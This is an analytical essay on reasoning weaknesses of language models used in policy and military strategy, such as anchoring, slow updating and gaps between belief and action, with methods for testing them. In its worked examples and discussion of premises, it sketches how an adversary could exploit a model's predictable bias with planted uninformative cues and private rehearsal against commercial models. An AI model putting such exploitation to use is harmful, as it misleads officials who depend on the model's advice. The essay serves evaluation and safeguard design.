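# Language models in policymaking and strategy: reasoning weaknesses and the evidence for safeguards

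## What models are asked to do, and the argument for caution

Large language models learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in response to written requests. Governments and armed forces use them to summarise documents, draft papers and compare options, and some have begun to let them carry out steps of a task without a person approving each one. Much of this work is routine. The harder cases are strategic decisions, where the result depends on what another party does, such as a rival state or the other side in a trade negotiation. Errors in these decisions have serious consequences, and someone may want to cause them deliberately. Research on such cases is new. For example, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) identifies several weaknesses and recommends safeguards, most of which its main experiments do not test.

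### Models and guardrails

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains to policymakers how a model produces a reply. The model splits the request into tokens, which are common word fragments or symbols. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Because the choice is partly random, the same request can produce different replies. The probabilities come from the training text, so a reply reflects what that text made likely, which may or may not match the facts. Fourie and colleagues compare the model to a calculator, but one that returns a plausible continuation instead of an exact answer.

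A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Whether those steps improve a decision is an open question for each kind of task.

"Guardrail", or "safeguard", here means any test, limit, check or human review that an organisation applies to a model's use in a decision. One example is a ministry comparing a model's forecasts with known outcomes before staff may rely on them. Another is a headquarters requiring an officer to write down a view before reading the model's. News reports often use the word for filters on harmful content, or for a vendor's limits on its customers. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* recounts a 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over such vendor limits, which covered mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A vendor's limits don't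 show whether the model reasons well at the tasks they permit.

### Three roles

How much a reasoning error matters depends on what stands between the model's output and its effect, and it helps to separate three roles.

When models are used to prepare material, they gather, summarise or draft it, and people then use the result to make decisions. In one civil example, a Pentagon team built an agent (a model connected to software so that it can carry out several steps of a task) for the White House task force on the 2026 football World Cup. The team's leader said the agent cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. In defence, Hale (2026) reported in *'Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* that Pentagon officials were using models to generate reports to Congress.

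A model that advises on a choice compares options or recommends one, and a person decides. The US Army's chatbot Staff Sgt. Star does this on a small scale when recruiters ask it which waiver an applicant needs. It draws its answer from a curated set of approved Army processes. A civil emergency agency could similarly ask a model which of two flooded towns should get the pumps first. This use is plausible, since ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* lists disaster response and resource allocation among the possible uses of the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT.

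When a model's role is to choose or act, its output takes effect unless somebody steps in. A benefits office would be using a model this way if it let the model grant or refuse small claims and officials looked only at appeals. In defence, the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, sets up a project called Agent Network to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The strategy does not specify which of those steps an agent may take without a person's approval.

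These roles overlap. A model that leaves an option out of a summary has made part of the choice, and a model that gives advice is in effect making the decision if nobody ever rejects its recommendations. Outsiders can also find it hard to tell which role a model played. Desmarais's *AI on the battlefield* describes American media reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and in preparing an operation against Iran's supreme leader. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations believed that the model did "more mundane tasks", such as collecting or analysing satellite images, and that people interpreted the results. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that everything happens in an interface, so outsiders do not see what the military is using. If neither the user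 nor a reviewer has recorded the model's role, there is little evidence for judging later whether it was used well.

### Present use

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini approved for controlled unclassified information. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it to all military personnel, civilians and contractors in an email quoted by Joint Base San Antonio. Two months later the platform had passed one million unique users, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By late June 2026 the department reported over 1.6 million users and said staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in the first six months.

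On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* put the platform's total at that point at more than 1.7 million unique users, out of more than three million personnel. On 24 September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that weekly figure to the Pentagon's top AI officer. The weekly figure is higher than the all-time total from three weeks earlier, so either use jumped or the two counts were made differently, and it would be unwise to infer a growth trend from them.

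None of these totals separates the three roles, so someone who tidied an email counts the same as someone who asked for options in a dispute with another state. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, quotes the Pentagon as saying that ChatGPT Mil supports "document-heavy unclassified work" including planning, policy, logistics and administration. That sounds mostly like preparing material, though planning and policy are where a draft most easily turns into advice. In civil policymaking, Fourie and colleagues think models are perhaps most capable as drafters, but they also see uses in collecting, interpreting and synthesising information.

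The January strategy aims to give all three million personnel access to leading models at every classification level. It directs officials to arrange with vendors so that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of public release, and to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. It also lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must clear "blockers". The contract wording would remove many vendor limits, so the department would have to rely more on its own safeguards.

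Those safeguards have been understaffed. The Vanguard USA's *GAO*, a digest of press coverage, reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. The auditors also found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete as of April. The vacancies make it less likely that one office is checking for weaknesses that all users share, but they do not prove that any particular use went untested, since commands and contractors can run their own tests.

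### Beliefs, best responses and exploitation

Game theory and probability provide terms for describing where a strategic decision went wrong. A belief is a probability that a decision-maker or model assigns to something nobody can observe directly, such as an opponent's intentions. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given that belief.

In an invented negotiation, a trade ministry faces a counterpart who is either bluffing or firm, and it thinks the two equally likely. Accepting the present offer is worth 2 to the ministry in either case. Holding out is worth 10 if the counterpart is bluffing and -10 if the counterpart is firm, because the talks then collapse. The expected value of holding out is zero, so the best response is to accept.

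Now suppose the counterpart makes a small concession, which bluffers do 60% of the time and firm negotiators 20% of the time. Bayesian updating means changing a belief by exactly the amount the evidence warrants, which is done by multiplying the old odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods. That ratio is 60/20 = 3, so odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, and the probability of a bluff rises from 50% to 75%. Holding out is now worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5, which changes the best response.

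A model advising the ministry could fail here in at least two ways. It might barely change its estimate after the concession, or it might correctly estimate 75% and still recommend accepting. These faults need different remedies, but a test that scores only the final recommendation cannot distinguish them.

Exploitability is how much an opponent who knows a player's habits can gain from them. Suppose the model gives too much weight to whatever it reads first. The counterpart opens with a stern letter, which is easy to send and carries no information because bluffers and firm negotiators would send it equally often. The model nevertheless starts from a 25% chance of a bluff. The later concession multiplies the odds by 3 as before, but this only brings the estimate back to 50%, and the model recommends accepting, in a memo whose every sentence might be true. If the counterpart was bluffing,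 the ministry has taken 2 where holding out would have brought 10.

### Invented facts and systematic weaknesses

That last point separates two kinds of error that public discussion often treats as one. The better-known kind is the invented fact. Fourie and colleagues warn that models can fabricate sources and figures, and that their fluent, confident prose makes these fabrications hard to spot. Still, a checker has something definite to verify, such as whether the cited report exists.

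A systematic reasoning weakness is a tendency to get a certain kind of judgement wrong in a predictable direction. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research on several, including anchoring, in which a first figure or early event influences a later judgement more than its value as evidence warrants. The survey also covers sensitivity to the order of information and to its framing, where two logically equivalent wordings of a question lead to different answers. Checking the model's sources does not reveal these weaknesses, because the fault lies in how the model weighed the material.

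Repetition separates the two fairly well, at least in principle. If a model's errors scatter at random, an analyst can put the question ten times and average the answers, and the errors partly cancel. If the model leans the same way each time, the average leans too, and the agreement among the ten answers looks like a reason for confidence. (An invented fact can also recur, of course, so this is a rule of thumb.)

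Song and colleagues trace the biases to three sources. Models pick up patterns of human error from the text they train on. The design of the networks favours some positions in a text over others, whatever the content. And training on human ratings can amplify the raters' biases. Their survey also reports that a bias that developers have reduced in one context often returns in another. A vendor's assurance about anchoring in price estimates, for example, is therefore only weak evidence about anchoring in estimates of an adversary's intentions.

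### The argument for caution

The case for putting specific safeguards around strategic uses runs roughly as follows.

1. Models' reasoning errors are systematic: in a given kind of situation they tend in the same direction.
2. An opponent who can predict an error can exploit it.
3. The explanation that a model gives for its answer may not reveal the error.
4. Many offices may share one model, so that a single weakness affects all of their decisions.
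5. Safeguards must therefore target the particular weakness, since general ones are likely to miss it.

The claim that errors are systematic is empirical and has the most evidence. But that evidence comes from particular models on particular tasks, and the models are often older than those governments now use. Somebody therefore has to test the model in use on material that resembles the decision.

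A predictable error can be exploited almost by definition, as the stern letter shows. Researchers still need to test whether a real opponent could learn the habit, feed the model the right material and gain enough to make the effort worthwhile. Sobotka and colleagues, for instance, infer that such an attack is possible from a bias they measured, but do not carry it out. An opponent does have one advantage over someone trying to read a human official, because it can buy commercial versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok and rehearse against them thousands of times in private. Researchers also need to measure whether lessons from the public versions carry over to the government ones.

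The third premise is also empirical. Sobotka and colleagues studied three openly available models, none of them among the products announced for GenAI.mil. In most comparisons, the estimates that the models gave in words were less accurate than estimates read from their internal activity. This is a reason to doubt that a clear explanation shows sound reasoning, but it doesn't show that explanations are useless.

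An auditor can check records to see whether offices share a model. For its first months, GenAI.mil offered only Gemini. Lopez writes that with three products side by side, users can get "a first, second and third opinion". That helps if the three make different errors. But Song and colleagues suggest that the biases come from human text and from design features most language models share. If so, three models may agree because they share a fault. Only testing them on the same questions would show whether their errors differ.

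The argument also depends on a plausible but usually unstated assumption that general precautions miss these weaknesses. Fourie and colleagues recommend checking a model's output against original sources and having human experts test it. Checking sources will catch fabricated figures but not a badly weighed judgement. An expert reviewer might catch the bad judgement or might share the bias, and experiments are needed to show how often each happens.

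None of this shows that officials would do better without a model. People anchor too, which is partly why models do. Judging a proposed use fairly requires giving people and models the same test.

The January strategy makes a different objection, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This does not challenge the premises, only whether they justify delay. It may be right for some uses, such as reports to Congress, where delay takes up staff time and bias can be corrected. It is much harder to accept as a general rule for decisions that an adversary is trying to influence, and the strategy does not estimate either risk. The 30-day target for new models gives an opponent less time to learn how a model behaves before it is replaced, but the department's own test results go out of date just as fast, and the replacement may well have the same weakness.

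## Testing whether a model acts on what it knows

In an invented case, a government has agreed with its neighbour to share a river in dry summers. A drought is coming, and the government can either rely on the agreement or hedge by buying water elsewhere. Relying is worth 6 to the government if the neighbour keeps the agreement and 2 if it doesn't. Hedging is worth 3 if the neighbour keeps the agreement, since the extra water was unnecessary, and 5 if the neighbour breaks it.

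If p is the probability that the neighbour keeps the agreement, relying is worth 6p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 4p, and hedging is worth 3p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 2p. The two are equal at p = 0.5, so the best response is to rely when p is higher and hedge when it is lower. For example, given a belief that p is 0.4, relying is worth 3.6 and hedging 4.2.

If the evidence supports 40%, a model that states 40% and recommends relying has estimated correctly but chosen badly. If the evidence supports 70%, a model that states 40% and recommends hedging has made a sensible choice based on an estimate that is too low. Both models would fail a test that scores only recommendations. A model that states 40% and recommends relying when the evidence supports 70% would pass, because its two errors cancel.

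Researchers sometimes use the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model knows the right option but fails to choose it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measured this gap by having models write out a standard calculation for choosing among options of uncertain value, then checking separately whether the calculation gave the right option and whether the model picked it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model moving around a simple grid correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction but went that way anyway. Such cases show that the gap exists, but not how common it is or how much harm it does. Sobotka and colleagues tried to measure the harm, and they looked for beliefs inside the models as well as asking the models what they believed.

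### Reading beliefs from inside a model

The study used three open-weight models, meaning models whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them and inspect their internal activity. They were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, where the number gives the billions of parameters. Each model played three games that hide something from the player:

- In repeated matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same moment, round after round. The model sees the payoffs and the full history. It has to infer how often the opponent plays each letter.
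- In Generalized Kuhn Poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet over up to three rounds. The opponents' cards are hidden.
- In The Chameleon, three of four players know a secret word and one, the chameleon, does not. Each gives a one-word clue, and then all vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon's identity is hidden from the others, and the word is hidden from the chameleon.

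The researchers got a stated belief by showing the model the game so far and asking, for example, for the most likely probabilities of the opponent's actions. To get an internal belief, they recorded the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes as it processes text, at the last point before it chose an action. They then applied a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. They fitted the weights on games where they knew the hidden fact and tested the probe on games it had not seen. They did not change the model itself.

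A probe fitted on thousands of solved games could be working out the answer by itself. The researchers checked this by training an equally simple predictor on the raw facts in the prompt, such as the payoffs and past actions. This predictor estimated the opponent's action frequencies nearly as well as the probe, which takes little more than counting. It stayed at chance on quantities that require inference, such as the game's Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own). The probe did well above chance on those quantities, so the model must have done some of the inference.

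The probe's output may still not count as the model's own belief. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that probes need labelled examples, which bring in information from outside the model. The probes learned from thousands of correct answers, whereas the models answered the verbal question without such training. This difference may explain some of the advantage of internal beliefs over stated ones.

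### How good the beliefs were

Internal beliefs were more accurate than stated ones in four of the five tasks: the opponent's action frequencies, the equilibrium, an opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. They were less accurate for the secret word, where the researchers couldn't use an ordinary trained probe and instead compared the hidden state with the model's internal representation of each candidate word. They attribute the reversal to this weaker readout, which seems plausible.

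The researchers told the models that their opponent in a matrix game was one of two types, and varied how much reasoning it took to work out which. Accuracy fell when the models had to chain inferences.

In the one-step task, the prompt gave each type's action frequencies, and the model only had to compare them with the record. In the two-step task, each type behaved differently in red and blue rounds, so the model had to keep a separate tally for each colour and match both tallies to a type. In the three-step task, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out how a player with those payoffs would behave, estimate how the opponent had actually behaved, and match the two.

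The larger models' beliefs were right more than 75% of the time on one-step tasks and less than 65% on two-step tasks. On three-step tasks, accuracy either fell further or levelled off, in some cases close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differ in other ways, so the number of steps may not explain the whole drop. Still, policy questions often require several steps. For example, an adviser judging whether a new trade minister is a protectionist may have to interpret the same vote differently before and after an election.

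The models sometimes made better choices when their beliefs were worse. In a follow-up, the researchers put the payoffs in the prompt at every level and counted how often the model chose the best response to the opponent's true type. The rate dropped from one step to two, then rose to 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen at three steps, where beliefs about the type were least accurate. The researchers suggest that the models may have reacted directly to the history and payoffs without identifying the type, or that the extra facts in the shorter tasks gave them more chances to make mistakes. A tester therefore cannot infer how well a model chooses from the accuracy of one belief, and a longer briefing does not necessarily lead to better choices.

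### What the models left unused

The main payoff test used 1,000 matrix games with payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 10. For each game, the researchers computed the best response to the model's internal belief and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's actual play. The best response had a higher expected payoff in about 95% of games for all three models.

The researchers scored the model's play as a mixture of A and B, weighted by the probabilities it gave to each. A model that puts 90% on the better action and 10% on the worse one earns slightly less than a player who always takes the better action, so the game counts as one in which the model could have earned more. The 95% figure therefore doesn't mean that the models picked the wrong action 95% of the time. The researchers report that scoring only the model's most likely action leaves their conclusion unchanged.

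On a scale where random choice scores 0 and a best response to the opponent's true strategy scores 100, Llama 3.1 70B scored 34.4. Acting on the belief read from its hidden state would have closed 96.2% of the gap to 100, raising its score to about 97.5. The researchers found the same pattern when they used the model's stated beliefs.

Some of the loss came from the letters used to label the actions. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but when it was labelled B the probability was much lower and varied widely from game to game. The model still favoured A when the researchers listed B first, so it was not simply favouring the first option. Relabelling the actions had little effect on the accuracy of the model's beliefs, so this fault lay in how it chose an action. With random payoffs, always picking A earns the same on average as picking at random,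 so a strong preference for one letter pushes the score down towards zero. If a staff paper labels its options A, B and C, the letters alone could sway such a model.

Two features of the design complicate the result. Because the payoffs are random, one action should beat the other whatever the opponent does in about half of the games. This is true of the paper's sample prompt, where B yields 9.6 or 7.9 and A yields 4.2 or 4.4. Picking A there is a bad choice, but not a failure to act on a belief about the opponent, because the right choice doesn't depend on one. The prompt also includes a warning that players may adapt their strategies, although the opponent never does. This warning might sometimes give a model reason to depart from the best response to past behaviour, but hardly a reason to prefer an action because of its letter.

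### Steering the belief

The researchers also altered the model's internal beliefs to test whether they drive its choices. In the middle of a game, they scaled up the trained probe's weights and added them to the model's hidden state. Without changing the prompt, this pushes the state in the direction the probe associates with a belief such as "this opponent plays B more often".

For comparison, the researchers also ran the model on a game in which the opponent really did behave that way. If the model's belief drives its choice, steering should move its play closer to its play in that game. This happened in around 70% of trials in the matrix games, where chance would give 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50%. Steering had no effect beyond chance in The Chameleon either, but the researchers steered with the same weak word readout as before, so that result is limited evidence.

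The beliefs have some influence on choices, but not reliably. The models may hold an accurate belief and use it poorly, or their choices may depend on a broader pattern of internal activity that the probe only partly captures. Sobotka and colleagues accept that steering can't decide between these explanations. They argue that in both cases accurate information was available to the model and went unused, and that the payoff comparison shows this without intervening on the model. That seems right, and it makes the payoff comparison stronger evidence than the steering results.

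### From small games to policy

These results may not apply to a ministry's own work. The games are tiny, and the matrix prompts list every payoff, while real decisions rarely come with a payoff table. Without one, a model might do worse because it has more to work out, or better because it has seen far more prose about negotiations than payoff matrices in training.

The researchers addressed part of this by retelling the games as business situations. The matrix game became a choice of strategy by a chief executive who regularly meets a rival, and The Chameleon became a hunt for a corporate spy among four analysts. The models' internal beliefs were still more accurate than their stated ones, with the same exception, and accuracy still fell as the number of steps grew. The researchers conclude that neither of the gaps they found is caused by abstract wording. But the reruns tested how models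 form and revise beliefs, not whether their choices follow from those beliefs, so they don't support the conclusion about choices.

All three models are also smaller than 100 billion parameters. For an appendix, the researchers ran the parts of the study that don't require access to a model's internals on three commercial models released between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. The first two wrote out their reasoning before answering, but GPT-5.4 mini did not.

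GPT-5.4 mini largely closed the gap between belief and action in games with two actions, where following its own stated belief would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of games. When the researchers added a third action, the figure rose to 28.1%. Few policy decisions offer only two options, so the second figure is more relevant. Neither is directly comparable with the 95% above, which concerns internal beliefs. GPT-5.4 mini also favoured one letter, in its case B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly did not favour a letter, and they stated more accurate beliefs in almost every setting. The paper reports the payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini, so it doesn't show how often the two reasoning models would gain by following their own beliefs.

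Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, report more encouraging results for reasoning models. They told each model how deeply its opponent would think and asked for the best reply. In one game, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. The best reply to an opponent who asks for 20 is 19, the best reply to one who foresees this and asks for 19 is 18, and so on. Most models followed such chains of reasoning to considerable depth, and reasoning models did so better than the rest. In another game, which involves multiplying averages, many of the errors were arithmetic.

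Unlike in the Sobotka study, the researchers here supplied the belief about the opponent. When they left the models to form their own, some stopped working out best responses in the harder games and switched to textbook equilibrium play or to rules of thumb, such as choosing a number at the end of the range. A model that chooses well when an official gives it a clear assumption may therefore choose less well when it has to supply the assumption itself.

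The word "belief" is also in dispute. Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can extract, and they acknowledge that this may not match the philosophical meaning. On one philosophical view, a system has a belief only if the belief predicts what the system does. An estimate in the hidden state that doesn't affect the choice would then not be a belief, and the "gap between belief and action" would need a different name, though the decision-maker would still lose the same payoff.

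*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) turned the philosophical view into a test. Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked the model 16 questions about each case. For some it had to give a probability, and for others it had to make a decision, a bet or a choice under stated costs. They then checked whether a single number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back.

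For the most capable models it could, and the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. A weak model might give an event a 60% chance and still refuse a bet on it at 2 to 1 odds, which is worth taking whenever the chance is above 33%. Such contradictions were much rarer among the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder also found that asking a capable model for a probability is a fairly good way to measure the belief behind its choices, which helps anyone who cannot probe the model.

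Their result is compatible with a payoff gap, because predictable choices can still be bad. A model that relied on the river agreement whenever its belief exceeded 30% would be consistent but would lose money whenever its belief was between 30% and 50%.

### Stated probabilities and diagnosis

Medical diagnosis is closer to policy advice than a matrix game is, because the prompt doesn't state the value of each outcome. This also makes the results harder to interpret. If a model estimates a 30% chance that a patient has heart disease and still diagnoses it, the model may be ignoring its estimate, or it may treat a missed case as far worse than a false alarm.

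Yamin and colleagues devised a test of consistency that doesn't assume how a model weighs such errors. They gave models clinical evidence on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The model stated the probability of the condition in one conversation, and in a separate one it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

They then checked whether, among patients with the same stated probability, the model's choices gave further information about who was really ill. If so, the model had used knowledge that it left out of its estimate. They also checked whether the choices shifted, as they should, towards actions that make more sense for a sick patient when the stated probability rose.

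The models' stated probabilities did not fully capture what their choices revealed, but the gaps were small for the strongest models. More reasoning seems to narrow the gap. On heart disease, knowing the true diagnosis improved predictions of GPT-5's choice by about 16% when it reasoned minimally and by about 4% when it reasoned at length. The improvement was also smaller with longer reasoning in the other three settings.

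Most violations of the second check involved deferring. Several models chose consistently between "ill" and "not ill" but were erratic about when to decline to answer, though GPT-5 with extended reasoning showed no significant violations. Erratic deferring matters for any office that plans to let a model settle easy cases and pass hard ones to a person, because the plan relies on the model to decide when to defer.

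A model can pass both checks even if its stated probability is inaccurate or did not cause its choice. Yamin and colleagues say their tests can refute a claim of consistency but not prove one.

### Running the test from outside

An evaluator with ordinary access to a commercial model can run a version of this test with nothing more than prompts and a spreadsheet.

1. **Write cases in which the belief decides the answer.** For the river agreement, that means records of past summers that support probabilities on both sides of 50%. Random payoffs will not do, since they waste half the cases on choices that need no belief. The payoffs should vary too, or the model can pass by relying whenever the neighbour has usually kept its word. If relying on a broken agreement pays 0 instead of 2, for example, the threshold rises from 50% to 62.5%.

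2. **Ask for the belief and the choice in separate conversations.** This stops one answer from shaping the other. Both prompts must describe the other party in the same way. In *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), a study of card and board games, the belief prompt assumed an opponent that nobody could exploit and the action prompt described no opponent at all, so some of the mismatch it measured may come from the wording. Each question also needs several repetitions. Yamin and colleagues found that repeated answers to the same probability question had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If staff will in practice ask for the estimate and the recommendation together, the evaluator should test that version as well.

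3. **Compute the best response to the average stated belief, and the cost of departing from it.** Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli call this cost best-response regret. In the river game it is the distance between 2 + 4p and 5 − 2p whenever the model picks the worse option. At a stated belief of 48% the wrong choice costs 0.12, which is well within the noise of the estimate. At 10% it costs 2.4. The average cost therefore says more than a count of mismatches.

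4. **Compare the results with a fair baseline.** Random choices match the best response half the time when there are two options. *Instrumenting Failure* reports chance levels from 50% in Kuhn poker down to 12% in Liar's Dice. In the cases where the model's action responded to the state of the game, a Qwen model beat chance by 19 percentage points and a Mistral model by 17, while an OLMo model fell slightly below it. For the estimate itself, the standard is what a careful person could infer from the same evidence. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) warns that a comparison with someone who knows the hidden truth lumps "did not know" together with "knew but did not act". If the neighbour kept the agreement in seven of ten similar summers, an answer near 70% is reasonable even if the evaluator has written the case so that the neighbour will break it.

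5. **Swap the labels, and separately swap the order.** Suppose the model states 40% and recommends relying when relying is option A. If it switches to hedging once hedging becomes option A, it is following the letter. If it recommends relying under both labellings, the letter is not to blame, and the evaluator should look for a general preference for cooperation or a mistake in the arithmetic. The lean can go either way, as GPT-5.4 mini showed, so a test that looks only for a preference for A may miss it. The whole test is worth repeating with three or more options.

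If officials don't agree on payoffs or don't want to write them down, the evaluator can use a weaker test like the one in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), which offered models contracts for tasks and asked each model for its chance of success. The researchers looked for the probability threshold that best separated accepted contracts from refused ones, and counted how many decisions fitted it. For the river agreement, the evaluator would plot how often the model recommends relying on it against the model's stated probability. If the line doesn't rise, the model's estimates don't predict its advice. If it rises sharply at some probability, officials can decide whether they would use the same threshold.

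## Testing for anchoring and for slow updating

Even a model that always chose the best response to its own estimate would give bad advice if it formed or updated that estimate badly. In the river case, a number near the top of the briefing might shift the estimate even though it is unrelated to the neighbour. Or the model might hardly change its estimate after the neighbour does something revealing. An evaluator can measure both faults with ordinary prompts.

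### The anchoring index

The standard test for anchoring puts the same question to a model in two versions, in separate conversations. One version mentions a low irrelevant figure before the question, and the other mentions a high one. The evaluator repeats each version many times, takes the median answers and divides the difference between them by the difference between the figures:

anchoring index = (median after high figure − median after low figure) ÷ (high figure − low figure)

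Suppose a tester tells the model that a random-number generator has just produced 10% in one version of the prompt and 60% in the other, then asks how likely the neighbour is to keep the river agreement. If the median answers are 22% and 42%, the index is 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4. An index of 0 means that the random number had no effect on the median answer, 1 means that the answers shifted by as much as the random numbers did, and a negative index means that they shifted in the opposite direction. If the payoffs justify relying on the agreement only when the probability is above 30%, the random number alone would reverse the advice.

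Psychologists developed this kind of test for people. In a 1974 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people who had seen the random number 65 estimated that African countries made up 45% of the United Nations, while those who had seen 10 estimated 25%. The estimates differed by 20 points and the random numbers by 55, a ratio of about 0.36, so the model in the example anchors about as much as those people did.

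The prompt has to make clear that the figure is irrelevant. If a briefing mentions that countries in similar treaties complied 60% of the time, a sensible adviser moves their estimate towards 60%, and an index of 0.4 may even be too low. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) deals with this by presenting the same numbers both as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and as values from a "reliable reference source". It then subtracts the index for the generator from the index for the reference to get a measure it calls source selectivity. A model that scores 0.7 with the reference and 0.1 with the generator has the same average as one that scores 0.4 with both, but only the first distinguishes evidence from a random number.

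The same design includes a version of each question with no anchor, which shows whether the low anchor, the high anchor or both shifted the answer. It also uses logarithms so that the index compares ratios, which suits costs, troop numbers and other quantities that can range from tens to millions. The anchors are the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5. For a project that cost 100 million, they would be 150 million and about 67 million. If the model answers 120 million with the high anchor and 80 million with the low one, its answers differ by a factor of 1.5 and the anchors by a factor of 2.25. The index is log 1.5 ÷ log 2.25, or 0.5.

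*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports Owusu and Feldman's finding that models resist anchors when they are confident and follow them when they are unsure, whether or not they are right. An evaluator who tests a model on well-known facts may therefore get a low anchoring index that doesn't hold for questions about another government's intentions. The test questions should be about as uncertain as the real ones, which usually means using past cases that the model is unlikely to have read about.

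### How models respond to irrelevant figures

*Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) reported an early test of anchoring in a language model. The test adapted a 1995 experiment in which Kahneman and Karen Jacowitz asked students to estimate quantities such as the length of the Mississippi. The researchers put 14 such questions to GPT-3, with anchors set a fixed percentage above or below the true answer. The model routinely changed its estimate, and it tended to move towards the anchor.

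Written answers can hide part of the anchoring effect. A model's most likely answer might be 30% after both a low and a high anchor, yet the model might assign more probability to higher answers after the high one. To detect such shifts, *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) computed the probability that a model assigns to each of 101 possible answers, from 0% to 100%, and compared the probability-weighted average answers after each anchor. The questions followed the United Nations experiment, some with the original anchors of 10 and 65 and others with pairs the same distance apart, from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90. The overall results exclude the original question because it may appear in the models' training text.

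The averages mostly moved towards the anchor, but the size of the shift varied widely between models. Valencia-Clavijo also ran each prompt with every combination of its parts present or missing, to estimate how much the anchor contributed to the probabilities. Those estimates did not always match the shift in the answers. The six models he tested, among them GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, are small and old, so his method is more useful to an evaluator than his results. The method requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to chosen answers. Without that access, the evaluator has to repeat the question and look at the whole spread of answers as well as the median.

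More recent models anchor too, at least in bargaining. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) repeated an earlier price negotiation experiment with what were then frontier models, in 100 games where a model bargained against a copy of itself. Anchoring was as strong or stronger when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, so more varied answers are not necessarily less biased. The study also found that the models' opening prices clustered around common, salient amounts whatever the seller's costs were. An index based on figures in the prompt would miss this, because no one had supplied those amounts. An evaluator can detect it by changing the costs and checking whether the opening price changes with them.

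### Earlier verdicts and actions on file

In official work, the anchor is more likely to be an earlier assessment in the file than a random number. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested this kind of anchoring in models reviewing computer code for security flaws. They gave eight models, five open and three commercial, the same code with a note about a previous analysis, which reported the code as safe in one version and vulnerable in the other.

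The average effect was 23.5%, on a measure based on how often a model flags flawed and sound code under each note. Most models followed the earlier verdict, but some went against it. The average over eight models is therefore a poor guide to how another model will behave, and an evaluator needs to record the direction of the shift as well as its size.

A previous analysis is evidence of a sort, so some movement towards it could be reasonable. But the models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw, and precision, the share of alarms that were correct, stayed nearly flat. The notes changed how readily the models raised an alarm but didn't make them better at finding flaws. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that the output format, which limited explanations to ten words, may have constrained the models' reasoning. Across the three kinds of context they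 studied, including who wrote the code and how the task was worded, judgements about flaws that take some understanding of the code were generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible as judgements about flaws with a recognisable pattern. If the same holds outside software, judgements about another state's intentions would be among the more susceptible, because they rarely come down to spotting a pattern.

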